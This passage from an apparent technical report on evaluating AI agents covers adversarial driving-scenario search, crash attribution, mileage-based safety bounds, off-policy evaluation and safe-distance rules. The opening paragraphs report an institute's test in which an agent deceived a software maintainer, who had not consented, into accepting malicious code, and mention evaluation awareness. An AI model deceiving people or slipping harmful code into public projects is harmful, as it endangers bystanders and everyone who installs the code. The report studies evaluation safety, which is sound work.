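The people who played customers in the τ-bench studies had agreed to take part. WildChat's users had agreed to share their conversations, and replaying those conversations doesn't expose them to a new agent. The software maintainer hadn't agreed to anything. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to notify the users the agent had contacted, but no one had asked for their consent beforehand.

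Asking maintainers for consent beforehand would make the test less realistic, since a maintainer who expected deception would probably check new code more carefully. A developer could instead recruit maintainers who agree that the agent may try to deceive them at an unspecified time over several months. But they could consent only for themselves, and malicious code accepted into a public project could harm everyone who installed it. The maintainers would therefore need to work on an isolated copy of the project.

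In the July test, a member of the public who suspected the malicious code opened it in a secure, isolated environment, which limited the damage it could do. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended more on people's vigilance than on any technical barrier.

According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk security tests after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and it was ready to resume most of the paused tests. Tighter restrictions protect bystanders but may make a test easier to recognise. That drawback is worth accepting when a test could lead an agent to attack or deceive people, because a developer can report a score with a warning about evaluation awareness but may be unable to undo harm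 to someone who never agreed to take part.

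## What does an adversarial search prove if the adversary is unrealistic?

Crashes are rare, so a driving planner can go through thousands of ordinary simulated scenes without meeting one it handles badly. Adversarial scenario generation finds failures faster by automatically searching for ways the other agents could behave that make the agent under test fail. The opponents trained to beat KataGo came from such a search, but in Go every legal move is fair. In traffic, a simulated driver can always swerve into the test car, and a crash that no driver could have avoided is not evidence against the planner. The search must therefore limit how the simulated drivers can behave.

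### The search as an optimisation

In the notation used earlier, J(π, h′) is the agent's expected score among counterparts that behave according to h′. An adversarial search looks for

minimum over h′ in F of J(π, h′)

where F is the set of behaviours that the developer accepts as plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, set the problem up this way and then train the driving agent on the scenes that the search produces. Other methods use a penalty instead of a fixed set. They maximise

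closeness to a crash − λ × implausibility

where a larger λ keeps the simulated drivers closer to ordinary driving. Either way, the developer's choice of F or λ does much to determine what the search finds.

### Limits learned from ordinary traffic

CAT turns a recorded scene into a dangerous one in four steps:

1. It takes one other vehicle in the scene and has a prediction model, trained on real traffic, propose 32 paths for the next eight seconds, each with a probability.
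2. It retrieves the last five paths that the agent under test drove in the same scene.
3. It multiplies the probability of each proposed path by the chance that the path would hit the test car, with slightly more credit for earlier collisions.
4. It makes the vehicle follow the path with the highest product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other car stays in its lane with probability 0.3, cuts in with probability 0.02, and swerves across two lanes with probability 0.001. Staying in its lane never causes a crash, the cut-in causes one on four of the test car's five past paths, and the swerve causes one on all five. Multiplying each probability by the share of past paths that end in a crash gives 0, 0.016 and 0.001, so CAT chooses the cut-in. If only the swerve led to a crash, CAT would choose the swerve, because the method sets no minimum probability.

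In 100 test scenes, a trained driving agent crashed in 14% with the recorded traffic and in 69% with CAT's.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method, STRIVE. It uses a neural network trained to represent each vehicle's future movement as a short list of numbers and to estimate how likely each list is. STRIVE adjusts these numbers for all the surrounding vehicles at once, rewarding closeness to the test car and penalising unlikely driving, departures from the recording, and crashes between the other vehicles. It raised the collision rate of a rule-based planner from 1.2% to 27.4% in the same scenes.

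### Physics, traffic rules and real crashes

Physical limits are easier to define. A developer can reject any path on which a car accelerates, brakes or corners harder than real cars do. But these limits rule out very little, because a driver can cross into oncoming traffic for no reason without exceeding them.

*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also rejects paths that break traffic rules or involve more than one vehicle hitting the test car. The search caused a crash in 92.6% of scenes, and in 92.4% when counting only scenes that met both the physical limits and the traffic rules. The limits barely lowered the crash rate, but the test car repeated its recorded path and never tried to avoid a crash.

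Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RCG* that the adversaries in CAT and in their own earlier method, SEAL, are too aggressive. They use real crashes as a guide instead. They started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents and kept about 144, leaving out those with poor images, too little lead-up or an unavoidable collision. Software then estimated the paths of 385 road users. They trained a model on ordinary traffic to place similar driving behaviours close together, and refined it with the crash data. From CAT's 32 proposed paths, RCG keeps the six that come closest to the test car and picks the one most similar to known unsafe driving.

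The resulting scenes were less dangerous. Driving agents got through 39.2% of them, compared with 32.1% of CAT's original scenes. In one example, SEAL's adversary drives across the test car's lane towards the edge of the road and gets hit in the side. In RCG's version, the two cars touch lightly as both turn into the same lane, which is much easier to imagine on a real street.

The evidence that RCG is more realistic is modest. When Stoler and colleagues added it to SEAL, the distribution of the adversary's accelerations moved closer to that in recorded traffic. Adding it to CAT hardly changed the distribution, and turning behaviour did not change with either method. They also compared the adversary with recordings of ordinary driving, but realistic crashes should differ from ordinary driving.

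Another drawback of relying on likeness to past crashes is that nearly all of those crashes involved human drivers. A self-driving car may have accidents that people don't, for example because it stops where nobody expects it to. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) go beyond past crashes by having a language model invent threats. They give it traffic regulations, driving-test questions and 14 official types of pre-crash situation. In one resulting scene, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked truck while another vehicle blocks the test car's view.

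### Too loose and too tight

If the adversary's behavior is only loosely limited, the search finds crashes that don't matter. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a version that kept the physics but not the learned traffic model. Without the traffic model, the adversaries accelerated about twice as hard and left the road more often, and more of the crashes were impossible to avoid.

Training on such scenes can also make a driving agent worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues trained one agent against cars that followed simple rules to steer into its path, and another against CAT's adversaries. In ordinary recorded traffic, the first agent completed 62% of its route on average and the second completed 72%. The first had become too cautious, but it still crashed slightly more often than the second.

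A tight limit can make failures hard to find. Rempe and colleagues found that a large penalty for unlikely driving made it hard to produce a crash in STRIVE, because its traffic model had learned from recordings that contained no collisions. They therefore removed most of the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to hitting the test car. This lets the search find crashes, but it leaves the limit weakest for the driver whose behaviour matters most.

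There may be no single correct limit on how implausible the simulated traffic can be. A limit based on recorded traffic excludes drunk or sleeping drivers if the recordings contain none, yet a planner will eventually meet them. A developer could run the search with several limits and report how implausible the traffic had to become before the planner failed. A planner that crashes after a small change to ordinary traffic has a more urgent problem than one that crashes only when another driver behaves bizarrely.

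### Which crashes count against the planner?

Even a plausible driver can cause a crash that the planner could not have prevented. STRIVE therefore searches for a path on which the test car would have avoided the collision, and discards the scene if it finds none. It found such a path for 87% of the rule-based planner's crashes. However, the search uses the other vehicles' future movements, which no driver would know.

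Another approach is to ask what a good driver would have done with the information available at the time. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses this standard where it gives no specific figure. According to the text published by the legal research site Lexploria, the system must then limit risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. Under this standard, a crash is an attributable failure if such a driver would have avoided it.

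Researchers turn the standard into a computer model of a driver. The Fuzzy Safety Model, one of the models associated with the regulation, takes 0.75 seconds to react and then brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared, more gently if the danger is smaller. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves in front of a test car travelling at 20. The gap shrinks by 7.5 metres before the reference driver starts to brake, and by about another 11 metres before the two speeds match, even with the hardest braking allowed. A crash therefore counts against the planner if the gap was 25 metres when the danger became apparent, but not if it was 12 metres.

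Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this test to their own generator, CARS, and to three others. CARS works as follows:

1. At every moment, it scores the surrounding vehicles by how likely each is to come into conflict with the test car. It switches to a new adversary only if that vehicle keeps the top score for several steps.
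2. A diffusion model trained on real traffic generates the adversary's movements, after reinforcement learning has taught it to approach the test car and hit it.
3. When a crash occurs, CARS replays the adversary's path exactly and puts the reference driver in the test car. The reference driver keeps to the original route and can only brake.
4. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the failure is attributable to the planner.

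They repeated the last two steps with a Japanese model of a careful driver and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance rules. The table shows the percentage of each generator's crashes that each reference driver avoided, and the percentage of time steps at which the adversary broke physical limits.

| Generator and setting | Fuzzy Safety Model | Japanese model | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Physically implausible steps |
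|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 36.39 |
| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 12.94 |
| Rule-based interception, city streets | 21.1 | 36.4 | 15.0 | 73.08 |
| CARS, city streets | 88.7 | 79.7 | 97.1 | 0.04 |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4 | 63.8 | 80.9 | 0.00 |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5 | 52.0 | 70.7 | 2.32 |

CARS produced 408 crashes on city streets. All three reference drivers avoided the crash in 73.8% of these cases, and none did in 2.2%. The main result also held when Xiao and colleagues replaced the planner without retraining the adversary. With the planner that differed most from the original, 86.0% of crashes were attributable.

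These results are good evidence that counting crashes alone is misleading, but the comparison with earlier methods needs care. SafeSim's figure rests on only about 29 crashes. The rule-based interception method was inspired by CAT but does not choose among realistic paths as CAT does, so its 21.1% is not a measurement of CAT. STRIVE's 7.3% is not directly comparable with the 87% of crashes for which Rempe and colleagues found a way out, because their check allowed steering and used hindsight, whereas the reference driver only brakes. In their experiments, STRIVE's most common crash was head-on, which braking alone often can't prevent.

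The same restriction probably helps explain the lower figure on roundabouts, where cars approach from the side. Xiao and colleagues point out that 88.7% is a minimum for the share of crashes that some possible driver could have prevented, since a driver who could also steer might have avoided more. Careful humans might have prevented a smaller share, because the reference driver may react better than they do.

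CARS also does not search directly for attributable crashes. Its adversary's training reward includes terms for approaching and hitting the test car, but none for whether the reference driver would have escaped. Its high attribution rate seems to come from adversaries approaching in a smooth, physically plausible way, which gives a good driver time to respond.

### Is the reference driver another counterpart model?

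Attribution brings back only part of the problem of building a faithful model of a human. The reference driver is such a model, but unlike a counterpart model, it doesn't have to make mistakes as often as people do. It only has to represent a standard of competence, which regulators can set much as they set a speed limit. If they choose 0.75 seconds as an acceptable reaction time, that may be unwise, but it can't be unfaithful because it isn't a claim about how quickly people react.

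A developer who uses the standard to conclude that a careful person would have avoided a crash is making an empirical claim. In 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, one of the regulation's two driver models generally braked later than the human drivers had. Comparing a planner with a slow reference driver will excuse crashes that people would have avoided. The gap between 79.7% and 97.1% in the CARS results shows how much the choice of model can matter.

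The CARS adversary responds to the planner as it approaches, but it repeats a fixed path when the reference driver takes over. The reference driver then meets a car that can't react to it, as a planner does in log replay. Suppose the adversary times its arrival at a junction to hit the planner's car from the side. If the reference driver brakes a little, the adversary passes harmlessly in front, although it would have waited if it could still react. The reference driver may therefore face an easier opponent than the planner did, which would make too many crashes look attributable to the planner.

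Freezing the adversary's path is reasonable if the adversary represents an inattentive driver who would not have reacted. Xiao and colleagues could test how much this matters by letting the adversary pursue the reference driver too, within the same physical limits.

The law may also require a judgement about how likely the adversary's behaviour is. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a proposed amendment to Regulation 157 would bar the system from causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions". Comparing the system with a reference driver can help establish whether a crash was preventable, but whether it was foreseeable depends partly on how often real drivers do what the adversary did.

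### A weakness is not a failure rate

A failure found by an adversarial search proves that a weakness exists, even if the simulated behaviour is rare, as long as that behaviour is possible and the simulator's physics are accurate. When Rempe and colleagues sorted STRIVE's crashes by type, they found that their planner could not avoid most cars approaching head-on or from behind, whatever its settings, because it was unable to change lanes. They had built the planner with this limitation, but the result shows that the search can lead an engineer to a real fault. Even an unrealistic adversary can expose a real fault if that fault would also cause trouble in ordinary traffic.

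The share of scenes in which the search succeeds is not a failure rate, however. A crash rate of 69% among CAT's adversaries says nothing about how often the planner would crash on the road, because CAT deliberately picks the most dangerous path it can find. The real rate depends on how often people drive that way:

crash rate = Σ_b p(b) × c(b)

Here p(b) is the probability that the counterparts do b, and c(b) is the probability that the planner then crashes.

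As an invented example, suppose another car cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the planner crashes in a fifth of these and never otherwise. The crash rate is then 1 in 50,000 encounters, so a developer who simulated ordinary traffic would need about 5 million encounters to see 100 crashes.

Importance sampling gets the same answer with far fewer runs. The developer simulates dangerous behaviour more often than it really occurs, then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate. If q(b) is the probability of b in the test, the estimate from n runs is

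estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ p(b) / q(b), summed over the runs that crash

In the example, the developer could make half of the encounters dangerous cut-ins. Each crash then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. 1,000 runs would produce about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimated crash rate would be 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 50,000.

The best-known use of this idea in driving is *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023). Feng and colleagues wanted simulated drivers to learn when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They reported that evaluating a self-driving car in the resulting traffic was 1,000 to 100,000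 times faster than in ordinary simulated traffic. They also drove a real automated car on test tracks among virtual vehicles.

A speed-up of this kind is measured against the same model of human driving, so it can't correct errors in that model. Suppose one in five dangerous cut-ins causes a crash, and the model gives such a cut-in a probability of 1 in 10,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000. The real crash rate is 1 in 5,000, but the estimate will be 1 in 50,000. More runs will only make the developer more confident in a figure that is ten times too low. The error cancels in a comparison of two planners only if both crash in the same situations.

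The developer can correct this kind of error in p(b) without waiting for anyone to crash, because cut-ins are much more common than crashes. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters, recordings of 100,000 encounters should contain about 100 cut-ins. The correction assumes, though, that drivers won't adapt to the new car by cutting in front of it more often.

The results of most adversarial searches can't be converted into failure rates by weighting them afterwards. This kind of weighting, called importance sampling, requires a known probability q(b) that the search tries each behaviour b, and that probability must be above zero for every behaviour that could cause a crash. CAT always picks the path with the highest score, so the crashes it finds can't be weighted this way.

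### When the search finds nothing

As in games, finding no failure may only mean that the search was weak. For example, against a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, CAT caused a crash in 71% of the 100 test scenes when it used one of the car's past paths, and in 86% when it used five. A developer using the weaker version would therefore have missed a crash in about 15 scenes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also found more crashes by using the planner's response to revise attacks it had avoided. This raised the success rate by between 7 and 14 percentage points for three types of driving agent.

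The search may also leave out whole categories of danger. CAT, STRIVE and CARS all use vehicles as adversaries, never pedestrians or cyclists, and CARS controls only one adversary at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 500 scenes can't cover every situation likely to cause an accident.

A search that finds no failures is more informative if the developer defines a space of situations and covers it. For example, a developer could test cut-ins at every gap from 5 to 50 metres and every speed difference from 0 to 15 metres per second, in steps of 1 metre and 1 metre per second, which takes 736 runs. If the planner passes them all and behaves the same way every time, it handles those 736 cut-ins in the simulator.

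Extending the claim to a gap of 20.5 metres requires assuming that the planner doesn't behave very differently between neighbouring points. It might do so if, for instance, the planner switches from braking to swerving at a certain distance. The number of runs also grows quickly as features are added, and ten features with ten values each would need 10 billion. If the other car holds its speed after cutting in on every run, the result doesn't cover a driver who cuts in and then brakes.

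## What can be guaranteed with no model of the counterparts?

A simulated result is only as trustworthy as the model of the counterparts behind it. A developer can do without that model by testing the agent with real people, by reusing records of how real people responded to an earlier agent, or by assuming only that people stay within certain limits. In two-player zero-sum games, low exploitability gives a guarantee against every opponent, but that guarantee doesn't extend to driving or customer service, which are not zero-sum.

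### Clean runs with real customers

Suppose a refund agent serves n real customers and never pays the wrong person. If it has the same probability p of failing in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer can rule out any value of p that would make a clean run very unlikely. The usual threshold is 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the highest failure rate that the developer can't rule out is

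p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 conversations can be 95% confident that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%.

The calculation needs no model of how customers behave, because the trial samples real customers. It does assume that later customers will resemble those in the trial. That assumption could fail if the trial ran in the week after Christmas, when many conversations may be about unwanted presents and few about late deliveries. The shop must also notice every failure, and the human trials of τ-bench showed that customers' own reports aren't enough for this.

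### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars by treating each mile as a trial. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common events:

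| Event | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A test run with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, and about 96 people would die during that driving. Safer cars would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate.

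Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. But at least two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that the first such crash, in San Francisco in January 2025, was not Waymo's fault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviews the company's reports to regulators.

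These deaths count even if other drivers caused them, because the human rate of 1.09 includes all deaths regardless of fault. With two failures instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3. If there were only two deaths, Waymo's mileage therefore rules out a rate above about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human rate. The observed rate would be 0.7, which is lower than the human rate, but two deaths are too few to show that this isn't luck. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

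The national figure is also an imperfect benchmark because crash rates depend heavily on where people drive. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where it operates and 1.95 in Phoenix. The two rates also count crashes differently. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles. If one of the cars belongs to a self-driving fleet, the fleet's record shows one crash in 100 miles, although nobody drove any worse. Waymo avoids this problem by counting vehicles involved in crashes rather than crashes.

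Real trials give much stronger evidence about common events. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but IIHS, an insurance-industry research group, also found a large reduction. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) estimates that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles.

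IIHS could not make the same estimate for any other company, because US regulators require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo published its driverless miles. Without the mileage, an outsider can't tell whether a fleet with few crashes is safe or just rarely drives.

### Growing in stages

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. Waymo's record doesn't contradict this, because the company accumulated most of its miles by carrying passengers, which exposed the public to the risk being measured.

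Staged deployment limits how many people face that risk at once. The developer starts with a small number of interactions and expands only if they go well. The rule of three shows how fast it is reasonable to grow. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n. If the next stage is g times as large, the expected number of failures in it could be as high as

g × n × 3/n = 3g

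A shop that expands tenfold each time therefore risks about 30 wrong refunds at every stage, while one that doubles risks about 6. The actual number should be smaller if the shop stops expanding as soon as it finds a failure. But getting from 300 conversations to 300,000 takes ten stages by doubling, compared with three at tenfold growth.

This works less well when a single failure could kill someone. Developers of self-driving cars then need to look for less serious events that could precede a crash, such as driving into a closed lane.

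Waymo's experience in California shows both the value and the main weakness of testing in stages. The company tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In November 2026, the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways after its cars repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one incident, three cars drove into a closed section of Highway 101, though Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. This was the second such halt in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

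The regulator withdrew one stage of the service and left the rest running. Waymo had already driven hundreds of millions of miles but had learned little from them about freeway construction zones. A clean record on city streets gives a bound only for city streets. The company describes its freeway mileage as limited and leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers.

People may also adapt to the agent as it becomes more common, so a larger fleet may meet traffic that the smaller one never did.

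### What an update does to the record

A bound from real trials applies only to the agent that took part in them. If the developer changes the software, the miles driven before the change measure how often a different agent failed.

Waymo's total rose from 170 million miles in December 2025 (according to Understanding AI) to 271.3 million in June 2026, or about 17 million miles a month. If Waymo released new software every month, a release that drove for its month without a death would support an upper bound of about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the US human rate. To cover 275 million miles with one release, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months, without fixing any faults it found.

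Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because dividing them would leave too little data for each. It notes that studies of earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, often combine products from several manufacturers. Combining releases is a reasonable way to measure how the service has affected road safety so far, but the result is an average, and a new release with a serious fault could spend weeks on the road without visibly changing it. Waymo tests each new release separately against acceptance criteria before using it.

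Miles driven by an earlier release are still evidence about a new one if the developer has good reason to think the new release is no worse. *Driving to Safety* considers only miles and failures, not reasons of this kind. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list about system safety, describes research that starts from the developer's confidence in the car's safety before it goes on the road. The writer considers this more realistic, since nobody would build a self-driving car without first taking many precautions.

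An invented example shows how much a developer's initial confidence matters. Suppose a car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 5. A good car has a 78% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death, and a bad one has an 8% chance. After such a run, a developer who was 50% sure the car was good should be about 90% sure, and one who was 90% sure should be about 99% sure. Both learn something useful from less than a fifth of the 275 million miles. But if the initial 90% came from tests in simulated traffic, the conclusion still depends on the model of other drivers.

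### Reweighting records of an earlier agent

Trials with real people are expensive partly because the developer usually learns only about the agent that took part. Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old agent's interactions to estimate how a new agent would have done. It works only if the old agent sometimes did what the new one would do. The simplest version also requires the old agent to have chosen its actions at random, with probabilities that the developer knows.

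Let μ stand for the old agent and π for the new one. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new agent's score, from n records, is

Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × Rᵢ

In record i, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ is what the old agent did and Rᵢ is the resulting score. The fraction is the new agent's probability of taking that action divided by the old agent's. If the old agent rarely took an action that the new one would take often, the few records of it get a large weight.

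For example, suppose an old refund agent offered each customer either a refund or an exchange, choosing at random. It offered a refund with probability 0.9 if the item was faulty and 0.2 if the customer simply didn't want it. The new agent would always offer a refund. The shop has 1,000 records, half for each kind of return. These invented figures are for the conversations in which the old agent offered a refund:

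| Item | Conversations | Satisfied customers | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 450 | 360 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 |
| Unwanted | 100 | 50 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |

The other 450 conversations, in which the old agent offered an exchange, get a weight of zero. The estimate is therefore (360 / 0.9 + 50 / 0.2) / 1,000, or 65%. Averaging the 550 conversations with a refund offer would give 75%, which is too high because most of them concerned faulty items, and customers with faulty items were happier with a refund.

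The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many sets of records would be correct. Actions appear in the records in proportion to μ, and dividing by μ cancels out that weighting. The developer doesn't have to predict how a customer will react to a refund offer, because the records contain real reactions.

Researchers use the same arithmetic, called importance sampling, to turn simulated crashes into a crash rate. The weights in that case depend on how often real drivers do something dangerous, which the developer can only estimate, whereas the weights here depend on the probabilities of the agents' own choices, which the developer can record exactly.

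Recordings of human drivers don't meet this condition, since nobody knows how likely a driver was to change lanes. A company could record the probability of each choice its own driving software makes, but it would also have to make the software choose at random. That may be acceptable for two equally safe routes, but it would be reckless when deciding whether to pull out in front of a lorry.

### Why long conversations defeat the method

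For a whole interaction, the weight is the probability of the interaction with the new agent divided by its probability with the old one. By the formula at the start of this report, each of these is a product over all the steps, so the weight is

∏ₜ [π(aₜ | past) × h(bₜ | past)] / [μ(aₜ | past) × h(bₜ | past)] = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | past) / μ(aₜ | past)

The real counterparts' probabilities, h, appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. The developer can therefore estimate the new agent's score without knowing anything about h, however complicated people's behaviour is.

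The difficulty is that the remaining fractions multiply. Suppose the old agent chose between two equally likely actions at every turn, and the new agent always makes the same choice in a given situation. A record is useful only if the old agent happened to make the new agent's choice every time:

| Turns | Share of records that match | Records needed for 100 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 200 |
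| 5 | 1 in 32 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 105 million |

With 10,000 records of ten turns, only about 10 will match, and each match has a weight of 1,024. Every successful match therefore adds about 10 percentage points to the estimated success rate. If the true rate is 65%, the estimate has a standard error of about 26 points and can exceed 100%. The estimate is still unbiased, so its errors would average out over many sets of records, but a developer who has only one set may get an estimate that is far from the true rate.

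A language agent has so many possible messages at each turn that a new model will almost never repeat a whole conversation. A developer can avoid this problem by randomising a single decision, such as whether to offer a refund or an exchange first, and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. The weights then stay small however long the conversation lasts, but the method can evaluate only that decision. If the new agent also words its offers differently, the old customers' reactions no longer show how people would respond to it.

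Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) study bandit algorithms in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*. A bandit algorithm is an agent that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options and uses the results to make better choices later. The developer may have only one long record, in which every choice depends on what happened before. Praharaj and colleagues found that ordinary confidence intervals, which assume independent results, can miss the true value much more often than their confidence level implies.

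Their solution avoids weights and goes back to simulation:

1. Use the record to estimate the distribution of rewards from each option.
2. Run the new agent many times against simulated rewards from these distributions.
3. Widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in the first step.

The interval provably has the right coverage when the record is long enough, provided that the old agent tried every option often enough. The proof covers any new agent that the developer can run in simulation, but it assumes that the rewards from each option always come from the same distribution. A slot machine behaves like this, but a customer who has already turned down two exchanges is probably less likely to accept a third. The guarantee therefore does depend on a model of the counterparts, though one simple enough to learn from a single record.

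### A safe distance from any driver

A developer can also assume limits on what people can do instead of predicting what they will do. Researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye took this approach in 2017 when they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of safe-distance rules that Xiao and colleagues used as one of their reference drivers.

Its rule for following another car is based on the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as possible until it stops. Let v₁ be the test car's speed and v₂ the speed of the car ahead.

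1. The test car takes a time ρ to respond. In that time it might still be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. It travels at most v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of at most v₁ + aρ.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least b₁, so it needs at most another (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) to stop.
3. The car ahead brakes at a rate of at most b₂, so it travels at least v₂² / (2b₂) before it stops.

The gap has to be at least as large as the difference:

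minimum gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b₁) − v₂² / (2b₂)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The test car responds in 0.5 seconds, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and can brake at 4 m/s² or more. The car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

If the test car keeps this distance, and starts braking as soon as the gap shrinks to the minimum, it cannot run into the car ahead. This holds whether the other driver brakes for a cat, by mistake or to cause a crash. The formula doesn't depend on how often drivers do any of these things, whereas a simulation of the driver would need accurate frequencies.

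### The limits are claims too

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the formula are right. A developer can check most of them by testing the car, although braking also depends on the road surface. But b₂, the limit on the other car's braking, is an assumption about other people and their vehicles.

If the developer assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the minimum gap falls to about 32 metres. If the test car keeps that gap but brakes at only 4 m/s² when the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit the car ahead, after that car has stopped, at about 8 metres per second (29 km/h).

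The developer could set b₂ to the hardest braking that the tyres' grip allows, which no driver could exceed. Even that limit isn't safe in every case, because a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops much faster than its brakes could stop it. To allow for this, the developer would have to assume that the car ahead can stop instantly, and the minimum gap would be about 65 metres.

Larger gaps reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane of traffic moving at 20 metres per second with 32-metre gaps carries about 1,900 cars an hour. With 40-metre gaps it carries about 1,600, and with 65-metre gaps about 1,000. A long gap may also encourage other drivers to cut in, which leaves the test car too close through no fault of its own. It can brake to restore the distance, but the guarantee doesn't apply until it has.

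Keeping a safe distance does not protect against every danger. On a two-lane road, any oncoming driver could cross the centre line at the last moment. A car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could never use the road, so its developer has to assume that drivers usually keep to their side.

Changing the limits can also change the verdict on a crash. Xiao and colleagues compared reference drivers that sometimes gave different verdicts, and these drivers differ mainly in their limits on braking and reaction time.

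The following-distance rule also covers only crashes in which the test car hits the one ahead. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that involved driverless Waymos and injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Keeping a proper distance from the car ahead can make such crashes less likely, since it lets the test car brake more gently, but it can't rule them out.

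### When caution stops the robot

Very cautious limits can prevent an agent from doing its job. Suppose a delivery robot moves through a railway station at 1 metre per second, and its developer wants it to stop before anyone could walk into it. The robot takes half a second to respond and another second to brake, and travels 1 metre in that 1.5 seconds. If people can walk towards it at 1.5 metres per second without warning, they can cover 2.25 metres in the same time. The robot is therefore allowed to move only when the nearest person in front of it is more than 3.25 metres away, which in a busy station may not happen until the evening.

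Robotics researchers call this the freezing robot problem. People get through the same crowd because they expect others to step aside a little. A robot could do the same, but its safety would then depend on predicting how people respond to it.

Stopping isn't always the safe choice either. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge before the company had cleared that car for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it, but the fifth collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The Waymo hit nothing. Understanding AI found that when Waymos made mistakes in the crashes it reviewed, they were nearly always being too cautious, such as by stopping in the wrong place. A stationary car satisfies any rule about its distance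 to the car ahead, but other drivers still have to react to it.

### Limits on a language agent's actions

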